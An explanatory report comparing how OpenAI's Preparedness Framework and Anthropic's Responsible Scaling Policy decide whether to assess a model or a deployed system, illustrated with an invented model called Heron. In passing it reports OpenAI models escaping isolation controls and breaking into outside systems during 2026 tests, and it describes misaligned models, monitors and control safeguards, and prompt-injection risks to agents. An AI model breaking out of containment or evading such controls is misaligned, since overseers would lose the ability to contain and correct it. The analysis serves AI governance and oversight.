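# Model or System: What OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's Safety Frameworks Assess

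## Models, agents and what a safety framework can assess

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states how dangerous its AI would have to become before stronger safeguards apply, and what those safeguards would be. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies change often. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone.

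Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon; others concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then tests its AI. If the results show that the AI has reached the threshold, the developer must tighten security against theft, add protections against misuse, or both. Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

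These promises are looser than their if-then form suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the highest score was 34%. Still, the frameworks have started to carry legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

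A trained model is different from the product a company builds from it, and the difference has grown as companies have begun to sell AI that takes actions as well as answering questions. It therefore matters what a safety framework covers, and companies differ on this. Amazon defines its thresholds as "model capabilities". Meta asks what "frontier AI" would uniquely enable someone to do. NVIDIA sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. The California law refers to frontier models, and the European code mostly does too.

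### One model, three products

A model is a trained network, which in practice is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. An invented model called Heron, for example, takes in text, puts out text and then stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model on its own is not an agent, because it has no memory between calls and no tools to act with.

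Heron's developer sells it in three forms, all with identical weights. The first is a chat window where a user types a question and reads the reply. The second is a coding agent with a terminal, a program for typing commands to a computer. Heron still produces only text, but when that text contains a command, the surrounding software runs the command on the customer's machine and feeds the result back to Heron as new input. This repeats until the job is finished or a time limit ends it. The third is an always-on assistant that reads the user's email as it arrives, keeps notes from week to week, and pays bills from the user's account.

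The difference is mostly in the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls, keeps memory and lets it act over many steps. A tool is a function the scaffold gives the model, such as a web search, the terminal or a payment service. Many engineers call the scaffold a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the running loop. Gertler and colleagues see little use in this distinction because running agents keep reassembling those instructions and descriptions, so the two words can safely be treated as synonyms.

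A permission is a rule about which actions the agent may take on its own, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. Heron's assistant might pay a $40 bill on its own but have to ask before paying a $400 one. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits what the agent's programs can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxes because either can fail while the other works. The coding agent could delete a customer's project without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

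A system is a model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the environment it acts in. This definition is somewhat broader than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, defines a system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface, and calls the surrounding context the deployment environment. The broader definition is useful for Heron's assistant because much of its risk comes from an inbox that any stranger can write to. An agent product is a system that people buy or use to carry out tasks by taking actions. The coding agent and the assistant are agent products, while the chat window is a system but hardly an agent.

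These boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Developers often do the later rounds of a model's training inside a particular scaffold, so the weights come to reflect some of the ways that scaffold works. The law does not settle where the boundaries lie either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulations such as the EU's AI Act try to give model providers and system providers distinct obligations, which presupposes that someone can tell models and systems apart. According to the European Commission, the Act does not legally define "AI agent", and its rules for models and for systems both apply to agents.

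### Four questions in place of one

The unit of assessment is the object that a framework's developer tests, rates and attaches safeguards to. There can be more than one such object, because in practice a developer makes four separate choices. Heron's developer could choose "model" or "system" for each.

| Question | If the answer is the model | If the answer is the system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment? | Heron finishes training | The developer gives the assistant access to payments |
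| What does the threshold describe? | An ability of Heron, such as finding unknown software flaws | Something the assistant could do with its tools and accounts |
| What do the testers test? | Heron, in whatever setup brings out its best performance | The assistant as customers receive it |
| What do the safeguards attach to? | The weights: secure storage, training to refuse | The product: payment limits, approval prompts, monitoring |

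A safety framework can address the model at some steps and a system or product at others without contradicting itself, and this is normal. Suppose the developer promises to assess every newly trained model, and sets the threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its testers give Heron a terminal and a practice network, since a model without tools cannot break into anything. If Heron succeeds, the developer must put monitoring and access limits on each product before release. The trigger and the threshold concern the model, the test runs on a system that no customer will use, and the safeguards apply to the products.

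The mix does affect what gets missed, though. Suppose the developer releases the chat window in March and the assistant in September, on the same weights. Because only a new model triggers an assessment, the framework does not require one in September, or require anyone to check whether the approval prompts on payments work. Changing the trigger to "every new product" would force an assessment in September, but if the threshold still describes only what Heron can do, the assessors could reuse the March rating. A system-level trigger therefore does little good unless the threshold or a safeguard test also takes the system into account. Stelling and colleagues make a related point about safeguards in general, that better scaffolding can change the threat and so require new mitigations even when the model's own capabilities stay the same.

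Developers still have good reasons to assess the model. A thief who copies Heron's weights isn't bound by the assistant's payment limits or approval prompts and can build any scaffold around the weights. The weights are the right object to assess for that risk, and even a careful study of the assistant would be almost useless. Testing the model also takes less work than testing each product when a developer sells dozens of products built on one set of weights.

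The three frameworks differ in what they assess. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assesses deployments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assesses models but includes usage in some thresholds, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies models by training run.

### Elicitation, and why a strong test is not a product test

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for example with better scaffolds, more computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to elicitation.

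The scaffold, or harness, can greatly affect how well a model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites a result from SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of 50 tasks in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 12% in the commercial scaffold Cursor. The comparison did not hold computation equal, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an assessor who had tried only OpenCode would have reported a sixth of the success rate the model achieved in Cursor. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that an evaluation tests the harness along with the model, and that a restrictive harness can artificially cap the result.

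The number of attempts matters as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two ways of scoring an agent that gets *k* tries at a task. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one try succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

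If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is about 42%. A customer who wants bills paid correctly every month cares about pass^3. Someone estimating how dangerous Heron is should usually look at pass@3, because an attacker who loses little by failing can try again.

An elicited test is therefore meant to measure the most a model can do. If Heron stays below a threshold with a strong scaffold, many attempts and no filters, then the chat window and the coding agent are probably below it too. This inference makes it reasonable to assess a model once and apply the result to many products. It holds only if the test scaffold is at least as good as anything customers or thieves will build later, and scaffolds keep improving after a model's release.

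Knowing the upper limit of a model's ability also does little to identify a product's weak points. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in which a coding tool gave an agent access to a database, and text from ordinary users passed through the same channel as trusted commands, so it could act with the agent's full authority. A model with more or less skill might have been just as exposed. Heron's assistant, with its open inbox and payment access, has the same sort of problem. Testers will find it only if they test the assistant or something very like it.

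A test setup can also overstate the risk a product poses. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold under a production scaffold and its standing instructions, compared with the research setup. The figure comes from one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues rightly warn against reading it as a general safety multiplier. Still, the effect is large enough that a result from the research setup alone would be a poor estimate of how the product behaves.

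Any test of a model acting as an agent is strictly a test of a system. Anthropic likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. When a developer reports that it has tested "the model" for dangerous agentic abilities, it helps to know which harness it used and how that harness compares with the one in the product it sells.

### Model cards and system cards

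Developers publish many of their test results in documents called model cards or system cards, which were originally meant to describe different things. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what the model was for, which uses were out of scope, and how well it performed, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Both of the paper's worked examples were single models with one task. One detected smiling faces and the other detected toxic comments.

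Four years later, Meta published a prototype system card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Several models and a lot of ordinary software produce that ranking together, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that model cards could not give a full picture of the result. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and help recommend posts in another. The system card was meant to explain the whole system in terms a non-expert could follow.

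OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in 2023, credits both model cards and system cards in a footnote, which says that the document often analyses GPT-4 at the system level, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But much of the testing compared two versions of the model, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one that OpenAI launched. The card often describes GPT-4's risks by the behaviour of the early version, which OpenAI never released to the public. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published the same year for an image generator, covers more of the product, including protections outside the image model such as refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that screen users' requests.

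The terms "model card" and "system card" have since become less distinct. A menu in Anthropic's documentation lists a "Claude 3 model card" above a "Claude 3.7 system card", and a later page lists the Claude Opus 4.6 system card under the heading "Model cards". A reader who wants to know whether a developer tested the weights or the product has to read the description of the tests rather than rely on the title.

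## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: deployments as the unit

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, applies to deployments. It does not define "deployment", but OpenAI uses the term to mean putting a model or product into use under particular conditions, either with the public or among its own staff. OpenAI can therefore assess the same set of weights several times.

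The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High ability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical ability would create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys anything with a High ability. It must also have them during development of anything with a Critical ability, whether or not it plans a release.

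### What falls within the framework

Under Section 3.2, the Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose associated risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is an internal document in which OpenAI argues that the protections for a given deployment are sufficient.

Because of the last condition, a product can be dangerous and still need no new assessment. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, follows OpenAI's rules, rates Heron High in biology and writes a Safeguards Report for the chat window. The developer could then release a phone app with the same chat window, filters and users under the old report, because the app would create no new risk.

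OpenAI then gives four examples of deployments within the scope. A deployment that matches none of them could still meet the general conditions.

The framework lists every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally as an example of what it covers, without further qualification. This fits a little awkwardly with the general rule, since a new model might be no more capable than the last one and raise no risk that an existing report leaves out. Under this example, new frontier models get tested anyway.

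Agentic systems are another example, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Significant agents count even if only OpenAI's staff use them. This is the only example that names a system rather than a model, but its condition concerns ability, not access. Connecting Heron's assistant to a bank account lets it do more damage without making it more skilled, so it is doubtful whether that moves the capability frontier.

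The framework can also cover a significant change in how people can use an existing model, even if the model's abilities haven't improved. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The change has to be big enough that the Safeguards Report, or the Capabilities Report that records the model's test results, is "no longer reasonably applicable".

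The remaining example is an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly significant increase in abilities. A footnote adds that a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe its abilities have jumped. The footnote does not cover models derived from one above the threshold.

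OpenAI can also apply the framework before any release. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will assess a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

### An agent built on a High model

The harder case is an agent that reuses a model OpenAI has already assessed. Suppose Heron is High in cybersecurity and its developer has written both reports for the chat window. The developer now wants to use the same weights to launch the always-on assistant, which reads email, keeps notes and pays bills.

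Heron is not a new frontier model, so that example does not apply. The example about incremental updates applies only if the developer has trained Heron further for the new job and the result is surprisingly capable. The agentic-system example applies if the assistant can do something no earlier system could, such as keep up an intrusion for weeks because it now has a memory. OpenAI does not specify how large an increase is "substantial", or whether the frontier is its own or the whole industry's.

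The best candidate is the change in deployment conditions. An open inbox and access to payments are plainly new features, and they could undo the reasoning in the chat window's Safeguards Report. OpenAI allows such a report to include the argument that a model can't cause harm because it lacks the output channels or persistence to do so. That may be true of the chat window, but it is false of an assistant that sends money and keeps notes from week to week. If the old report relied on this argument, the developer would need a new report, even though Heron's skills haven't changed.

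Under the general rule, the developer would also have to do a new assessment if the assistant's tools gave Heron a plausible chance of reaching Critical ability in cybersecurity or High ability in biology. However thorough the existing report is, it addresses the risks of High ability in cybersecurity but not those of the other two.

On a fair reading, most ambitious agent products would fall within the framework, but a developer that wanted to avoid the work would have some room to do so. Nearly every condition depends on an adjective or adverb that OpenAI doesn't quantify ("plausible", "substantial", "significant", "reasonably", "unexpectedly"), so two careful assessors could easily disagree about Heron's assistant.

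When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, makes the final decision. Top management appoints its members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group only makes recommendations about deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the deployment decision and can make it without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

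Outsiders would have trouble checking how the group uses this power. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, but OpenAI does not promise to publish a decision that a product falls outside the framework. It has handled agent products in more than one way. It gave ChatGPT agent its own risk rating, but covered dots, its always-on agents, in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them (OpenAI, 2026).

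### Systems, deployments and models

Even when a product clearly falls within the framework, it can be hard to tell what OpenAI has committed to test, because the framework's wording changes from step to step.

| Step | What the rule applies to |
|---|---|
| Deciding what is in scope | A "covered deployment" |
| Settling an ambiguous case | A "model" |
| Running the standard tests before deployment | Every "covered model" |
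| Judging whether a threshold has been reached | A "covered system" in one place, a "deployment" in another |
| Requiring safeguards for High ability | "Covered systems" |
| Adding safeguards during development for Critical ability | "Models" in one place, "systems" in another |

For a new model released on its own, the terms all refer to much the same thing, so the variation is harmless. For an agent, they refer to different things, and assessors could fairly base their tests on either "covered model" or "covered system". Those who took "covered model" literally would test Heron again, probably with the same result as last time, while those who started from "covered system" would test the assistant with its inbox and payment access.

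*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the second version, mixes systems and models in the same way. In it, "covered systems" reach High or Critical capability, but Capabilities Reports assess whether "a model" has crossed a threshold. The announcement also lists six releases for which OpenAI had already published results. Two of them, Operator and deep research, were agent products, so OpenAI was assessing some agents under the framework before it wrote the current scope rule.

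### Where the thresholds mention tools

Two of the six thresholds, both at the Critical level, explicitly describe a model equipped with tools. A model is Critical in biology if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the full process of engineering or making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, a criterion that does not involve equipment.

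The Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". Such a model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

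The other four don't describe the model as having tools. The High threshold for biology mentions tools only as a baseline, comparing the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. But some of these thresholds make little sense for a model without tools. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that only prints text cannot attack anything. The Critical threshold for self-improvement lists a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as one way to qualify. So the two explicit mentions do not neatly separate thresholds about systems from thresholds about models.

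All six make more sense as descriptions of what a model could do once properly equipped. The phrase "can be connected" supports this reading because it doesn't require any actual product to have the connection. So Heron could be Critical in biology even if its developer sold only the chat window. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, also supports this reading. It omits "tool-augmented" when it restates the threshold, but explains the rating as what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

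Taking tools away from an agent product therefore does not lower the model's rating, but it can still help the developer's case as a safeguard.

### Testing for the most an attacker could get

The rule on elicitation also suggests that the framework assesses the model. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an attacker could extract from the model it plans to deploy. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant. How much elicitation they do depends on the access OpenAI expects to give. If it planned to release the weights, for example, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could.

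For Heron, that could mean the most expensive setting, no refusals and a scaffold that no customer will use. Like any elicited test, this would give almost no information about the assistant's own weak points, such as whether a stranger's email could trick it into paying a fake invoice.

Most of this testing is automated, and each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may be High or Critical. The scores go into the Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether the model has crossed the real threshold. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or weeks of probing by outside experts.

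OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. If Heron just misses an indicative threshold this year, a better scaffold could push it over next year with no change to its weights. OpenAI says that it takes this uncertainty into account, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no schedule. If a customer built the better scaffold, OpenAI would not have deployed or updated anything, so the scope rule would not clearly require a new assessment. A new assessment would then depend on OpenAI's vaguer promise to reassess.

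One way to deal with a lower bound is to assume that the true value is higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, says that the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This errs in the right direction, but it depends on OpenAI recognising when a result is inconclusive.

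### Why safeguards depend on the deployment

The half of the framework that deals with safeguards is much more clearly about deployments. OpenAI first identifies plausible ways severe harm could arise in the proposed deployment. For each one, it picks safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a level of performance they must reach. The Safeguards Report combines this with an estimate of the remaining risk.

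OpenAI could hardly do this once per model, because the same safeguard can work in one deployment and fail in another. Monitoring users is useful when every request passes through OpenAI's servers, but anyone who can download the weights can avoid it. Identity checks help only if a product is restricted to certain users, such as known security researchers. Heron's chat window doesn't need approval prompts for payments, but the assistant's safety may depend on them.

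The framework separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions of its own accord. Against malicious users, OpenAI may argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Against a misaligned model, it may cite human approval of actions, monitoring by a second AI, and limits on internet access and credentials. These safeguards are mostly features of the system around the model. OpenAI also suggests ways to test them, such as having testers act as a hostile agent to see whether the monitors detect them.

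Before adopting this approach, OpenAI reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A safeguarded model may score badly because it refuses the test questions, so a low score is weak evidence of whether a determined attacker could get past the refusals.

Some requirements still apply to a model regardless of how it is deployed. A model that reaches High capability in any category needs stronger security, largely to prevent theft of its weights. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

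The judgement may also be less specific to each deployment than it sounds. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments should need few new ones and little new testing. Reuse is efficient, but an assessor could easily carry over a safeguard from a chat product to an agent without noticing that the agent can get around it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, argues more broadly that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems mostly right. OpenAI does promise to set a performance level for each safeguard, but it chooses the level itself, and the overall standard is only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

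The requirements on misalignment are also inconsistent. The main table of thresholds requires safeguards against misalignment only for High capability in cybersecurity, and only for large-scale internal deployment. A later table lists a "potential response" that would require a misalignment report for a High rating in any category. An always-on agent rated High only in biology would need a misalignment report under that response, but no safeguards against misalignment under the main table.

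### The 2023 version

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tied testing more closely to training. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI was to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. It would test models before and after adding safeguards.

A doubling of computation is much easier to check than a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". But the doubling rule on its own would miss an agent built on an already trained model. It would also miss some better models because, as OpenAI explained in the second version, advances in reasoning had by 2025 made it possible to unlock new abilities with less training than before. The current scope rule is less precise but covers more cases. This is probably a good trade for agents, though it makes OpenAI's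 compliance harder to verify.

The second version also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels, which had played no role in operations, and moved persuasion out of the framework. It added the Safeguards Report, which the current scope rule depends on.

### The Frontier Governance Framework covers models

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document has a different scope, covering "frontier models" as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Those legal categories depend partly on computation thresholds, which the Preparedness Framework does not use. The rules mainly cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that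 a model gets around human oversight.

The top tiers for cybersecurity and biology repeat the Critical thresholds almost word for word, including the phrase "tool-augmented model". But the harm threshold is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The framework covers agent products indirectly. For models subject to the EU law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. One example is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Giving Heron's assistant access to payments might well qualify. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, even if the model has new connections.

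OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework's commitment to assess a new agent as a deployment in its own right therefore appears to be largely voluntary.

### The missing third version

In the second version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. No third version seems to have appeared by early December.

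OpenAI arguably did not break a promise, since it had written "expect". It is still awkward, because the second version spells out safeguards and security controls only for the High standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the protections it had added and judged them sufficient for release, but it did not give a general Critical standard that readers could apply to the next model.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used more cautious wording, saying the company would "evolve" the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

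The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during internal tests, shows why the company might want this. An internal test may not count as a deployment. The rule on checkpoints can bring an unreleased model into the framework, but only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, so it may miss models that OpenAI underestimates. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

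Later statements suggest that training runs may also come to trigger assessments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) can continue. OpenAI described these as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Until OpenAI incorporates these ideas into a new version of the Preparedness Framework, the April 2025 scope rule still determines when an agent needs an assessment.

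## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: models, with usage in some thresholds

Under its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decides what to assess based on its models. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's "covered deployment", and a new product on an old model doesn't trigger an assessment by itself. However, one of the policy's four thresholds depends on how people use an AI and what it can access, and Anthropic's published risk estimates depend heavily on filters, access limits and monitoring. Systems therefore matter much more when Anthropic estimates a risk than when it decides whether to do an assessment.

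Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's law, in separate documents.

### Levels for models, then for safeguards

Anthropic built the first version, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The term covered both models and their safeguards, so calling a model "ASL-2" described both its danger and its protections. Version 2.0, in October 2024, used the term only for safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities rather than to broad categories of model.

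Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons needed stronger protection against both theft and misuse. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed the stronger protection against theft and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

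Both thresholds describe abilities, but the rules on misuse applied to products. Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from any generally accessible system. It also had to plan how to detect and fix failures in the deployed system, and explain how a model would meet the standard when it ran in a partner company's environment with different safeguards.

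### What started an assessment in version 2

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran quick preliminary checks on new and existing models "as needed". If the checks showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, it needed a full assessment too. A model could count as "notably more capable" in either of two ways.

One was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms. A model with *K* times the effective compute of an older one performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have if Anthropic had trained it with *K* times as much computation. This test concerns the trained network and would not detect a new product.

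The other was the build-up of six months' worth of fine-tuning and "other capability elicitation methods". A footnote describes these methods as a broad category that includes "improved prompting and agent scaffolding", so better scaffolds counted. The footnote doesn't mention tools, though Anthropic elsewhere listed fine-tuning for tool use among the minimum steps in elicitation. A tool that made a model better at dangerous tasks would probably have counted too. It is much more doubtful that a connection to a bank account would have, since it adds access rather than ability.

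Even for scaffolds, this had limited effect. Anthropic had no way to measure how much such improvements added, so it set the next assessment for six months after the last. If Heron's developer had finished a full assessment in January and launched a coding agent with a far better scaffold in February, the next assessment would still have been due in July. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order one sooner but did not have to.

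Anthropic tried to cover the gap by forecasting. In a full assessment, testers removed safety training that might hide an ability and considered the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker could use. They also allowed a margin for techniques that might become widely available in the following months, in case someone stole the weights or modified the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. This is a sensible way to account for better scaffolds, but it doesn't address the risks of an assistant with an open inbox.

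The six-month interval replaced a stricter three-month one in the first version of the policy. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. It also admitted that it had finished its last round under the old rule three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

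### Risk Reports in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) observed that language models had been "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first version, and could now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. But its main reason was a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused to add safeguards while less careful developers carried on, it argued, the world could end up less safe. The old thresholds had also proved ambiguous, and Anthropic sometimes couldn't be sure whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by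 the end.

Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, which are periodic public accounts of the risks of Anthropic's models and how the company manages them. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about each covered model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic then estimates the risk that remains after those safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The estimate therefore applies to the model as Anthropic has deployed and protected it, which is close to what this report calls a system.

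The rules on scope, however, are written in terms of models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. The report covers Anthropic's "models and actions" as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic defines which models are in scope but not which actions, though "actions" could easily include launching a product. Every publicly deployed model is in scope. An internally deployed model is in scope if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in a prior Risk Report.

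At a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" counts as in scope, so scope depends partly on how a model is used. If Heron's developer kept the model in-house to answer occasional questions, the report might not cover it, but it would if the developer had thousands of copies run experiments unsupervised, even with the weights unchanged.

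Version 3.0 compared internal models with Anthropic's public ones, whereas version 3.4 compares them with any model covered in an earlier report. Read literally, the newer wording could let an internal model appear in one report and drop out of the next, since its risks would no longer exceed those of a model already covered. The minimum rule would keep it in only if Anthropic was still using it for autonomous research on a large scale.

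Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model it has publicly analysed for them. It then has 30 days to publish.

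Anthropic had already published an analysis between reports under an earlier version of these rules. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the model's risk as very low but higher than that of previous models.

### A new product on unchanged weights

Suppose Heron's developer follows version 3.4 and covers the chat window in a February report. In March it launches the always-on assistant on the same weights. The rule on public deployments requires nothing, because the launch involves no model more capable than those the developer has already analysed. The rule on internal models doesn't apply to a public launch. The same would be true if Anthropic released a new coding or computer-use product on an existing Claude model.

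The next Risk Report might cover the assistant. Heron is in scope because it is public, and the report has to describe the safeguards for each in-scope model and discuss how well they work. If the assistant created a new way for a catastrophe to happen, a candid developer would include that in the report. But the developer wouldn't have to list its products or test each one, and the harm from an assistant paying fake invoices is far below the level the policy is meant to address.

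The first report required to take account of the assistant might not come until about seven months after launch. If the developer launched the assistant the day after a coverage date, the report for that date could appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that.

In the meantime, Anthropic must also either keep each safeguard as described in its Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the February report relied on a monitor that reads all of Heron's conversations, and the assistant ran outside that monitor, the developer would have to record the change. This commitment is the closest the policy comes to a duty about products, but it covers only the weakening of existing safeguards, not new access that they never had to handle.

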